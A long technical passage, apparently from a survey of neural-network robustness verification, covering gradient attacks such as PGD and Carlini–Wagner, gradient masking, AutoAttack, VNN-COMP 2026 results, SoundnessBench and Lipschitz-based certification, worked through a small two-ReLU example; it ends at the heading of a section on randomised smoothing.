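If a step leaves the ball or the permitted pixel range, P moves the point back to the nearest one inside. For the L_2 ball, the step usually follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length η. PGD normally starts from a random point in the ball and, if it fails, tries again from another. With 20 starts of 100 steps each, it needs 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes.

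Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, also describe the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of any example within a fixed radius. The attacker chooses a wrong class t and minimises

d(x, x′) + c·g(x′), where g(x′) = max(0, max_{i≠t} f_i(x′) − f_t(x′))

Here d is the distance, and g is zero once class t has the highest score. The constant c determines how much misclassification counts relative to distance. In the two-ReLU example, let t be class B, let d be the squared L_2 distance, and keep x2 at 0. For x1 ≥ 0, the attack then minimises

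x1² + c·max(0, 1 − 2·x1)

With c = 0.3, the minimum is at x1 = 0.3, which the network still classifies as A. With any c of 0.5 or more, the minimum is at x1 = 0.5, which equals the robustness radius. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD, but the attacker usually has to repeat the minimisation for several values of c.

### The two-ReLU example at ε = 0.6

At ε = 0.6 the square contains adversarial examples such as (0.6, 0), but the fast gradient sign method does not find one. At (0, 0) both ReLUs receive an input of exactly 0, where max(0, z) has no derivative. Common deep-learning software sets the derivative there to 0, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays at (0, 0). If the software used 1 instead, the gradient of class B's score would be (2, 0), and the attack would move to (0.6, 0).

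PGD does better because it starts at a random point. The result depends on which ReLUs are active there:

| Active ReLUs at the start | Share of the square | Gradient of class B's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1/4 | (2, 0) | moves right and succeeds |
| only the first | 1/4 | (1, 1) | moves towards (0.6, 0.6) and succeeds |
| only the second | 1/4 | (1, −1) | moves towards (0.6, −0.6) and succeeds |
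| neither | 1/4 | (0, 0) | never moves |

The attack succeeds within ten steps of size 0.1 if at least one ReLU is active at the start, and otherwise fails no matter how many steps it takes. The probability that k independent starts all fail is therefore 4^−k, which is 25% for one start, about 0.1% for five and less than one in a million for ten.

Gradient-based search still works much better than random testing. At ε = 0.51, adversarial examples fill only about 1% of the square, but PGD from a single start finds one three times out of four.

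### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack settles the query only if it succeeds, because a failed attack gives the same output whether or not an adversarial example exists. At ε = 0.4, every start fails because no adversarial example exists, while at ε = 0.6, a start can fail even though many exist.

The share of test images that survive an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and when the two are close, the true value is known almost exactly. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST tests, the two bounds were half a percentage point apart, so the attack missed adversarial examples for at most five of the 1,000 images. On Salman and colleagues' MNIST network with certified training, exact results from a mixed-integer solver showed that an attack had missed adversarial examples for about 1.1% of the test images.

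SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, treats a failed search for a counterexample as a proof. It samples the input region evenly, improves the most promising points by optimisation, and answers UNSAT if the outputs it has found stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers accepted 204 of its UNSAT answers and gave it two penalties. All but one of the accepted answers were on benchmarks with at most five inputs, where a tool can sample the region densely. The organisers accept an UNSAT answer unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so acceptance does not confirm that the property holds.

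### Gradient masking

A defence can defeat gradient attacks without removing the adversarial examples they are meant to find. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a developer defends the two-ReLU network by rounding each input to the nearest tenth. Small changes to an input usually leave its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. But the robustness radius has fallen slightly, from 0.5 to 0.45, because the point (0.45, 0) now rounds up to (0.5, 0), where the classes tie.

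An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by including it in the forward pass but treating it in the backward pass as if it left the input unchanged. This makes the gradients useful again.

Gradient masking can also happen by accident. Multiplying both scores of the original two-ReLU network by 1,000 changes none of its answers, so the robustness radius is still 0.5. But at (0.1, 0) the margin grows from 0.8 to 800. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and its gradient at this point is now proportional to e^−800. A computer rounds that to zero, so PGD gets stuck even though both ReLUs are active. An attack that uses the margin as its loss would still work.

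Masked gradients misled many developers into thinking their defences worked. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke seven defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Carlini and colleagues report that these were more than half of the defences accepted there. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke another thirteen, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the particular defence.

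*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still follows a 2019 checklist that grew out of such failures. Under this checklist, researchers should adapt their attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack, and check that each has converged, meaning that further steps would not improve it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack automates part of that checklist. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks and fixes their settings, so a developer cannot make a defence look stronger by choosing poor settings.

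| Attack | How it searches | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with automatic step sizes | 1 |
| APGD with a ratio of score differences | the same, but multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect | 9, one per target class |
| FAB | moves towards the nearest point where the answer changes | 9, one per target class |
| Square Attack | changes random square patches and uses no gradients | 1, with 5,000 queries |

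An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. This matters because different attacks may break different images. If two attacks each break 40 out of 100 images, with 30 in common, together they break 50. With the usual 100 steps per run, testing an image that survives all four attacks takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further forward passes.

Square Attack works in some cases where gradient-based attacks fail. It usually changes input values by the full radius, which places them at the edge of the ball. In the two-ReLU example, two of the square's four corners are adversarial at ε = 0.6, so trying corners at random would soon find one.

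Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard begun the same year, uses AutoAttack to rank robust classifiers. It also accepts lower accuracies obtained with stronger attacks, and it excludes some designs that AutoAttack cannot test reliably, such as networks whose gradients are generally zero.

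Researchers still use AutoAttack widely in 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* calls it a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images per model. Its settings are fixed, so it does not adapt to a new defence. A RobustBench score is therefore still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, though it is much harder to inflate than the result of a developer's own attack.

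### Provably nearest adversarial examples

An exact solver can measure how far an attack's best result lies from the true optimum. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to do this for the Carlini–Wagner attack. They tested a fully connected MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy, and an adversarially trained version of it. For each network and norm, they ran 90 searches, targeting each of the nine wrong digits for ten test images.

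Each search began with the adversarial example found by the attack, with its distance as the upper limit. Repeated Reluplex queries then narrowed the range until it was less than 0.001 wide. The table covers only the searches that finished, since only those prove that no closer example exists.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Mean distance from the attack | Mean provably nearest distance | Mean improvement |
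|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, L_∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| adversarially trained, L_∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| ordinary, L_1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| adversarially trained, L_1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In L_∞, the attack's distances were quite close to the minimum on average, but in many searches the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the attack's best one. For an image of a 9, the improvement on the adversarially trained network ranged from 21% to 47%. Carlini and colleagues traced the large gaps to local minima. From the original image, the gradient initially led away from the nearest example. Random steps before the descent helped little, but the attack found the nearest example when it started with a small step in the right direction, which they knew from Reluplex.

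The L_1 results for the ordinary network rest on six searches, too few for a conclusion. Their L_1 encoding probably contributed to the timeouts. It wrote each absolute value as

|x| = max(0, 2x) − x

which adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. The encoding with auxiliary variables described earlier needs no extra ReLUs.

The searches that timed out may also have been the ones where the attack did worst. When Carlini and colleagues included them, the average improvement for the ordinary network in L_∞ dropped to 6.0%. Reluplex had stopped those searches before finding the nearest example, so the drop doesn't show that the attack did better on them.

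The same data can be used to check for gradient masking, in which adversarial training merely hides adversarial examples from the attack. If that had happened, Reluplex would have found much closer examples than the attack did. For the 35 searches that finished on both networks in L_∞, the average distance to the nearest example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The gap between the attack and the exact result stayed about the same, at 12.3% before adversarial training and 11.2% after. The training therefore did increase robustness on average for these images, but in seven of the 35 searches the nearest example was closer afterward, by an average of 12.8%.

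The experiment shows that an attack can come close on average and still be far off on particular images. It used only one small architecture and ten images, so its results cannot establish how close attacks come on large networks.

### Why verifiers attack first

A complete verifier can skip a long proof if a quick attack refutes the property, so verifiers often run an attack first, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *SoundnessBench*. A failed attack adds little time. On several ACAS Xu queries in VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN returned a counterexample in about a third of a second, while many of its proofs took about two seconds. The difference can be far greater on harder networks.

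A solver can succeed where the attack fails because it does not need a useful gradient at its starting point. In the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.6, Reluplex also started at (0, 0), where every derivative is zero. It still found the adversarial example (0.6, 0.4) because the formula requires class B to score at least 1, and its repairs worked back from that requirement to the inputs.

Solvers are also useful when the ball is only slightly larger than the robustness radius. For example, an image's nearest adversarial example might be at a distance of 0.038 and the closest one an attack finds at 0.042, which are the averages for the ordinary network above. At ε = 0.04, the attack finds nothing inside the ball, but a complete solver with enough time returns SAT.

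Networks that use sign functions instead of ReLUs are also difficult to attack. A sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so its derivative doesn't show which way to change the input. On the binarised traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, PyRAT found one, and most other tools found none.

### Counterexamples in VNN-COMP 2026

α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples in the main track. SuperSimple, the baseline that relies on PGD to find them, found 1,007, or 85% as many. The difference is concentrated in a few benchmarks:

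| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP text classifiers | 662 | 662 |
| CORA image classifiers | 127 | 126 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 38 |
| TinyImageNet | 38 | 35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 |
| SAT ReLU | 50 | 34 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 |
| Six benchmarks on which SuperSimple has no results | 95 | 0 |
| All others | 85 | 79 |

More than half of the 175 missing counterexamples come from the six benchmarks without any SuperSimple results. They are weak evidence about PGD, since the tool may not have supported the networks or may have run out of time. The 662 easy counterexamples in the safeNLP benchmark, by contrast, raise SuperSimple's share. Without safeNLP, SuperSimple found 345 of 520, or 66%.

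On the standard image benchmarks, PGD found almost every counterexample that α,β-CROWN found. This is partly because counterexamples on these benchmarks are known only when an attack or a solver finds them. If neither does, the query counts as unsolved. On SAT ReLU, by contrast, half of the formulas have a known solution, and PGD found only 34 of 50. A counterexample there is an assignment that satisfies a 3-SAT formula, and gradients are a poor guide to such assignments.

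The organisers also tightened the rules for checking counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the input constraints to accommodate rounding errors. This in effect enlarged the ball, and a slightly larger ball can contain an adversarial example that the original does not. One tool could therefore prove the property while another reported a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Now the input must lie exactly within the specified region, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output falls short of violating the property by at most 10^−4, the tool still gets full points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

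A tool also has to write out its counterexamples correctly. Agate, an early-stage verifier from an independent developer, received 955 penalties in the main track. Its developer partly blames the poor performance on a last-minute bug that made Agate's counterexamples invalid.

### SoundnessBench and hidden counterexamples

When one verifier claims a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the proof is right. Zhou and colleagues addressed this by planting adversarial examples in networks during training. The networks are small, with two classes and inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, so that many verifiers can handle them.

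The construction starts with a random input and a radius of 0.2 or 0.5. A random change moves every input value by 98% to 100% of the radius, so the planted point lies near a corner of the L_∞ ball. One part of the training loss pushes the network to misclassify the planted point, but only by a margin of 0.01, because a larger margin would make the point easier to find. The other part is adversarial training, which removes the adversarial examples that PGD can find elsewhere in the ball.

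These goals conflict because learning to resist one attack can undo what the network learned about earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the attack points from the last 300 rounds of training and used them together. They also gave each network an equal number of inputs without a planted point, so a developer could not assume that every query was SAT.

Researchers built a benchmark by planting 260 adversarial examples in 26 networks. They kept a query only if two strong attacks, PGD with 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each and AutoAttack, found no adversarial example in its ball. Of the 260 planted examples, 206 met this condition, so PGD had missed a known adversarial example in each of those balls after five million gradient steps.

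The planted points are hard to find because they lie very close to the decision boundary. In one network with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to a correctly classified one was about 0.00026. A cube that extends this far in every direction would fill about 10^−82 of the ball's volume. A random start has practically no chance of landing inside that cube, and adversarial training has left few gradients that lead there. Adding more starts therefore does not solve the problem, unlike in the two-ReLU example, where ten starts almost always suffice.

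Most verifiers failed to find the planted points within 100 seconds, which is only a limitation, but three of them reported proofs of some properties that the planted points violate. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a bug in a bounding library that both use. The library computed bounds for average-pooling layers, which average neighbouring values, as if their windows never overlapped or left gaps. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou also gave false proofs, for networks with tanh activations and for transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, but nobody had identified the exact cause.

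VNN-COMP has since included its own versions of the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report in their account of the 2025 competition that every query in the benchmark had a counterexample, so an UNSAT answer almost certainly meant a bug. The 2026 version has 60 queries on two networks. Some of its properties appear to hold, since five tools each proved 14 queries.

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Proofs | Wrong answers |
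|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

SuperSimple's PGD search found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45, so a basic attack can miss dozens of counterexamples that other methods find within the time limit. It is unclear from the counts whether α,β-CROWN found its 45 through branch and bound or through a stronger attack, so they are not clear evidence for exact search. α,β-CROWN solved the most queries but ranked behind vibecheck on this benchmark because of the penalty for its one wrong answer.

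Hidden counterexamples would also help to check ACT's reported proofs of all 200 queries on the small vision transformers. In 2023, Marabou reported the same result on the transformer benchmark, but its proofs later turned out to be unsound. When Zhou and colleagues ran that version of Marabou on their own two transformers, it reported 19 of 20 false properties as proved. ACT did not enter SoundnessBench in 2026, and that year's version contains no transformers, but the original networks are public and would provide a direct test.

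## Certifying robustness with Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the margin can fall as the input moves, so it can rule out adversarial examples up to some distance, which a failed attack cannot do. Once the bound is known, certifying an image takes only one run of the network and no search. For networks trained normally, however, the bounds are usually so loose that the guaranteed distance is close to zero.

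### From margin to radius

Suppose that moving the input never changes the margin by more than L times the distance moved:

|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖

The smallest L that satisfies this for all pairs of inputs is the margin's Lipschitz constant. The margin at x′ is then at least m(x) − L·‖x′ − x‖. An adversarial example has a margin of zero or less, so its distance from x must be at least

m(x)/L

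*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, states a version of this certificate for general L_p norms. The certificate is valid for any L that is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but a loose bound gives a smaller radius. For example, using twice the true constant halves the radius. The proof fails if L is below the true constant, because the radius may then be too large.

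The method cannot produce an adversarial example, because L limits how steeply the margin can fall but gives no direction in which it falls that steeply. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot determine whether the ball contains an adversarial example when ε is larger than m(x)/L.

### The two-ReLU example in three norms

The simplest bound multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, since each layer can enlarge a change by at most its own constant. A ReLU has constant 1, because its output never changes by more than its input. An affine layer's constant is a norm of its weight matrix, and the choice of norm depends on how one measures distance.

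For L_∞, a layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. The hidden neurons have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the hidden layer's constant is 2. Class B's score adds the two hidden outputs, so the output layer's constant is also 2. The product is 4 and the margin at (0, 0) is 1, so the guaranteed radius is 1/4 = 0.25, the same radius that interval bounds prove.

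The exact Lipschitz constant is smaller, and equals the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns. For L_∞ perturbations, this norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The gradient (2, 0) has norm 2 and no other pattern's gradient has a larger norm, so L = 2. This gives a certified radius of 0.5, which equals the true robustness radius.

| Norm | Hidden layer | Output layer | Product | Exact constant | Radius from product | Radius from exact constant |
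|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| L_2 | √2 | √2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L_1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In L_2, a layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The hidden layer here lengthens every vector by exactly √2, and the product of the layers' constants is a tight bound. In L_∞, the product treats the hidden neurons as independent, as interval bounds do, and is too large.

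Many certifiers compute a Lipschitz bound for the whole list of scores instead of the margin. The margin depends on two scores that can both change, so the certificate then needs an extra factor. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the radius as m(x)/(2^(1/q)·L) with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which adds a divisor of √2 in L_2 and 2 in L_∞. In the example, this factor is unnecessary because class A's score never changes, but it reduces the L_2 radius from 0.5 to 0.35. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a check that avoids some of this loss by using a separate constant for the margin over each competing class.

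### Global and local constants

A global constant holds for all inputs, so a developer can compute it once after training and use it for every image. A local constant holds only within a region, such as the ball of radius R around x. It is never larger than the global constant and often much smaller, but the developer must compute it separately for each image, and the certified radius cannot exceed R.

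At the input (−2, 0) in the two-ReLU example, the margin is again 1, and the global L_∞ constant of 2 gives a radius of 0.5. Within a distance of 1, however, both ReLUs stay inactive and the margin does not change, so the local constant is 0, which certifies the whole ball of radius 1. The nearest adversarial example, (−0.5, 1.5), is at a distance of 1.5.

### Why the product bound is loose

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit the first bound of this kind to Szegedy and colleagues, in the paper that revealed adversarial examples. To measure how loose the bound is, Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 neurons per layer and only two inputs, few enough for a grid search over gradients to come close to the true L_2 constant.

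| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product of the layers' norms is about five times too large for four layers and more than a thousand times too large for ten. Multiplying the norms amounts to assuming that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies x1 by 10, the next multiplies x2 by 10, and each leaves the other coordinate unchanged. The product of their norms is 100, but together they stretch every vector by exactly 10.

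Scaman and Virmaux's improvement, SeqLip, accounts for some of this misalignment. It takes each pair of neighbouring layers and finds the ReLU slopes between them, each from 0 to 1, that stretch a vector most. In an idealised case, with random directions and one dominant direction per layer, this would divide the bound by about π for every layer of ReLUs. The gains in the table are smaller, at most a factor of eight.

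For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product is 3.62 × 10^7. With that bound, a margin of 10 would guarantee an L_2 radius of less than 3 × 10^−7. SeqLip lowers the figure to 5.45 × 10^6, but on layers this large it relies on approximations and no longer gives a guaranteed upper bound. Scaman and Virmaux did not determine how far either number is from the true Lipschitz constant.

### Semidefinite bounds

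LipSDP, which *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced, analyses all layers together. It compares two arbitrary inputs. If a ReLU's input changes by Δz and its output by Δh, then Δh has the same sign as Δz (or is zero) and is no larger, so

Δh·(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0

LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a non-negative weight and searches for the weights that prove the smallest bound. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

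The absolute value shows what this can gain. A network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The L_2 norms of its two layers are both √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true constant is 1. Let x change by Δ and the ReLU outputs by a and b. Adding twice each ReLU's inequality to the squared change in output gives

(a + b)² + 2a·(Δ − a) + 2b·(−Δ − b) = Δ² − (a − b − Δ)² ≤ Δ²

The added terms are never negative, so (a + b)² is at most Δ². The constant is therefore at most 1, which is exact.

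The matrix in the constraint grows with the total number of neurons, so the full method is impractical for large networks. Its designers offered faster, less accurate versions. They also suggested cutting a deep network into pieces, bounding the pieces in parallel and multiplying the results, which brings back some of the product bound's looseness. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy, and the speedup grows with depth. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP and its variants as much less scalable than the product bound.

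Developers can also impose such constraints during training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) applies them to randomly chosen parts of the problem in turn and reports reducing the bound for a CIFAR-10 network from 35.45 to 13.58.

### Computing the constant exactly

Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact L_2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that even approximating the constant is hard in L_1 and L_∞. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, then for any constant c < 1, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of N^c for every network, where N is the length of the network's description. Like the hardness results for verification, these results concern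 only the worst case.

Jordan and Dimakis also built LipMIP, an exact method based on mixed-integer programming. Ordinary mixed-integer verification encodes how the network computes its scores. LipMIP adds the backward pass that computes the gradient and maximises the gradient's size over the region. If the solver runs out of time, its current upper bound is still valid.

They used the exact values to measure the errors of other methods. The table below gives results for networks with 60 hidden neurons that distinguish a handwritten 1 from a 7, in L_∞ balls of radius 0.1. The last column shows how the average error affects m/L.

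| Method | Type of result | Time | Error in L | m/L compared with the exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound on L | 0.3 s | −42% | 172% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 21 s | −37% | 159% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0% | 100% |
| LipMIP with fractional binaries | upper bound | 0.2 s | +39% | 72% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 61% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 21 s | +114% | 47% |
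| Product of norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | 32% |

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* introduced FastLip, which carries bounds on the gradient through the layers. LipSDP's position in the table is partly due to its scope, since it bounds the Lipschitz constant for all inputs, while FastLip bounds it only within the ball. On networks trained on synthetic data and tested over a larger region, LipSDP's bound was 39% too high and FastLip's was 388% too high.

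LipMIP is a useful benchmark but a poor way to certify a single image. It must handle the same activation patterns as a complete verifier and encode more operations, yet the radius it returns can still be smaller than the true one. Even an exact Lipschitz constant gives the true robustness radius only if the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way from x to the nearest adversarial example. At (−2, 0) in the two-ReLU example, the exact global constant certifies a third of the true radius.

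### CLEVER and the trouble with estimates

CLEVER, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates a local Lipschitz constant by sampling. It computes gradient norms at many random points in the ball, records the largest in each batch, and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima to predict the largest norm anywhere in the ball. Dividing the margin by this prediction gives the CLEVER score. The method works on ImageNet networks far too large for exact methods, and the scores are usually smaller than the distances at which attacks succeed.

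A score below an attack's distance can still be above the true radius. In the two-ReLU example with the L_2 norm, only a quarter of the points around (0, 0) have both ReLUs active and a gradient of length 2. Five random points all miss that quarter about 24% of the time. When they do, the largest sampled gradient is at most √2, so m/L is at least 0.71, even though a tie occurs at distance 0.5. More samples solve the problem here, but in a network with thousands of inputs the steepest region can be too small for samples to hit.

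In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) summed up the objection as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In his counterexample, a staircase function rounds each input to one of a fixed set of levels before it reaches the network. The staircase's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER's gradient samples match those of a constant function and its robustness estimate is high. The rounded version of the two-ReLU network from the previous section also has sampled gradients of zero, though its true radius is 0.45.

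A staircase function is discontinuous, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and CLEVER's theory doesn't cover it. Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the constant finite but very large. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a point on one arbitrarily small. He added that rounding on a computer can create the same effect by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

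In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), CLEVER's creators replied that the score is meant for developers who know how their own network processes its input. These developers can treat the staircase as the identity in the backward pass, as attackers do against rounding defences. On a 121-layer ImageNet network, the average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without any defence, 0.102 with coarser pixel values and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masked gradients did not inflate the score.

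The reply deals with the staircase when the developer knows it is there, but it does not turn the estimate into a bound, and Weng and colleagues still call it an estimate. Jordan and Dimakis's figures show that CLEVER can err even without gradient masking. On ordinary digit classifiers, its estimate of the Lipschitz constant was 37% too low on average, which inflates the radius by more than half. The inflated balls may still contain no adversarial examples, because the exact m/L may be well below the true radius, but the estimated radius does not prove that they contain none.

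### Networks with a small constant by design

Developers can train a network whose product bound is already good instead of looking for a tighter bound on a finished one. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* does this with GloRo, a method that adds a class for inputs it cannot certify. The extra class's score is the runner-up's score plus the most the margin could shrink within ε, according to the Lipschitz bound. If the correct class still has the highest score, the input is certified. Ordinary training on these scores rewards both a large margin and a small Lipschitz constant. In the two-ReLU example at (0, 0), class B scores 0 and the L_2 constant is 2, so the extra class scores 2ε. Class A scores 1, so the input is certified at ε = 0.4 but not at ε = 0.6.

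A stricter approach gives every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the whole network also has a constant of at most 1 however deep it is. Orthogonal matrices are the natural choice, because they preserve the length of every vector. The hidden layer of the two-ReLU example becomes orthogonal if one divides its weights by √2. *Lipschitz Thinking* distinguishes three ways to obtain such layers:

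- A penalty in the training loss pushes the weights towards orthogonal matrices, but usually leaves them only close to orthogonal.
- A formula turns unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. The matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is one example, and for two-by-two matrices it gives a rotation.
- The training algorithm itself moves only among orthogonal matrices.

Murray points out that power iteration, a common way to compute a layer's spectral norm, approaches the norm from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certificate may be false. Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching the norm from above, although rounding errors in the network can still cause false certificates.

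ReLUs fit this design badly because they shrink changes wherever they are inactive. The earlier absolute-value network, built from two ReLUs, has a product bound of 2 even though its Lipschitz constant is 1. Many designs instead use activations that preserve a vector's length, such as sorting each pair of values or taking absolute values.

A small Lipschitz constant also limits the margin, so these networks need training that produces large margins within that limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares an ordinary ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz classifier on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin is 10.2, but a perturbation with an L_2 norm of about 0.07 reduces it to zero. Although the 1-Lipschitz classifier has a far smaller margin, its prediction is guaranteed not to change within an L_2 radius of about 0.24.

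### The largest results so far

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled a 1-Lipschitz network to two billion parameters, apparently the largest with a deterministic certificate. Their optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, using a fast approximation at each step and an exact correction once per pass through the data. The network combines information from neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some of its features by one position, instead of using convolutions. They prove that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

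| Data set | L_2 radius | Parameters | Generated training images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% |
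| ImageNet | 36/255 | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The gain from size is uneven. On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, BRONet, an earlier 1-Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% certified accuracy when trained with additional generated images. The two-billion-parameter network's certified accuracy is only half a point higher, though it was trained without those images and its ordinary accuracy is 4.7 points higher. At a radius of 1 the lead is larger, 22.4% against 14.2% for LiResNet, which has 51 million parameters.

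Hu and colleagues also tested network size on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. Making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference (26.9% and 26.8%). On CIFAR, networks beyond a certain size gained ordinary accuracy but lost certified accuracy, until they added generated images to the training set. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy, so each added image helps less as the set grows.

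This success has not extended to transformers. Standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies terms that depend on the input, and the slope of such a product can grow without bound, as the slope of x² does. Replacement layers with finite constants exist, but according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, no known transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

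### What an L_2 radius guarantees in L_∞

If every one of n input values changes by ε, the L_2 distance is ε·√n. An L_2 certificate of radius r therefore covers the L_∞ ball of radius r/√n and no larger one. A CIFAR image has 3072 input values, and √3072 is about 55.4, so an L_2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an L_∞ radius of only 0.65/255.

On 8-bit images, the radius of the L_∞ ball is less than one step, so the ball contains only the original image. The L_2 certificate still covers many other changes, such as moving one colour value by 36 steps or moving 1,296 of the 3,072 values by one step each.

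| L_2 radius | Image size | Guaranteed L_∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | CIFAR, 3,072 values | 0.65/255 |
| 108/255 | CIFAR, 3,072 values | 1.95/255 |
| 36/255 | ImageNet, 150,528 values | 0.09/255 |
| 1 | ImageNet, 150,528 values | 0.66/255 |

The conversion is just as unfavourable in the other direction. An L_∞ certificate of 2/255 covers only an L_2 ball of radius 2/255, because a larger L_2 ball would allow a single value to change by more than two steps. But it does cover a change of two steps in every value at once, which has an L_2 length of 111/255.

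### Randomised smoothing

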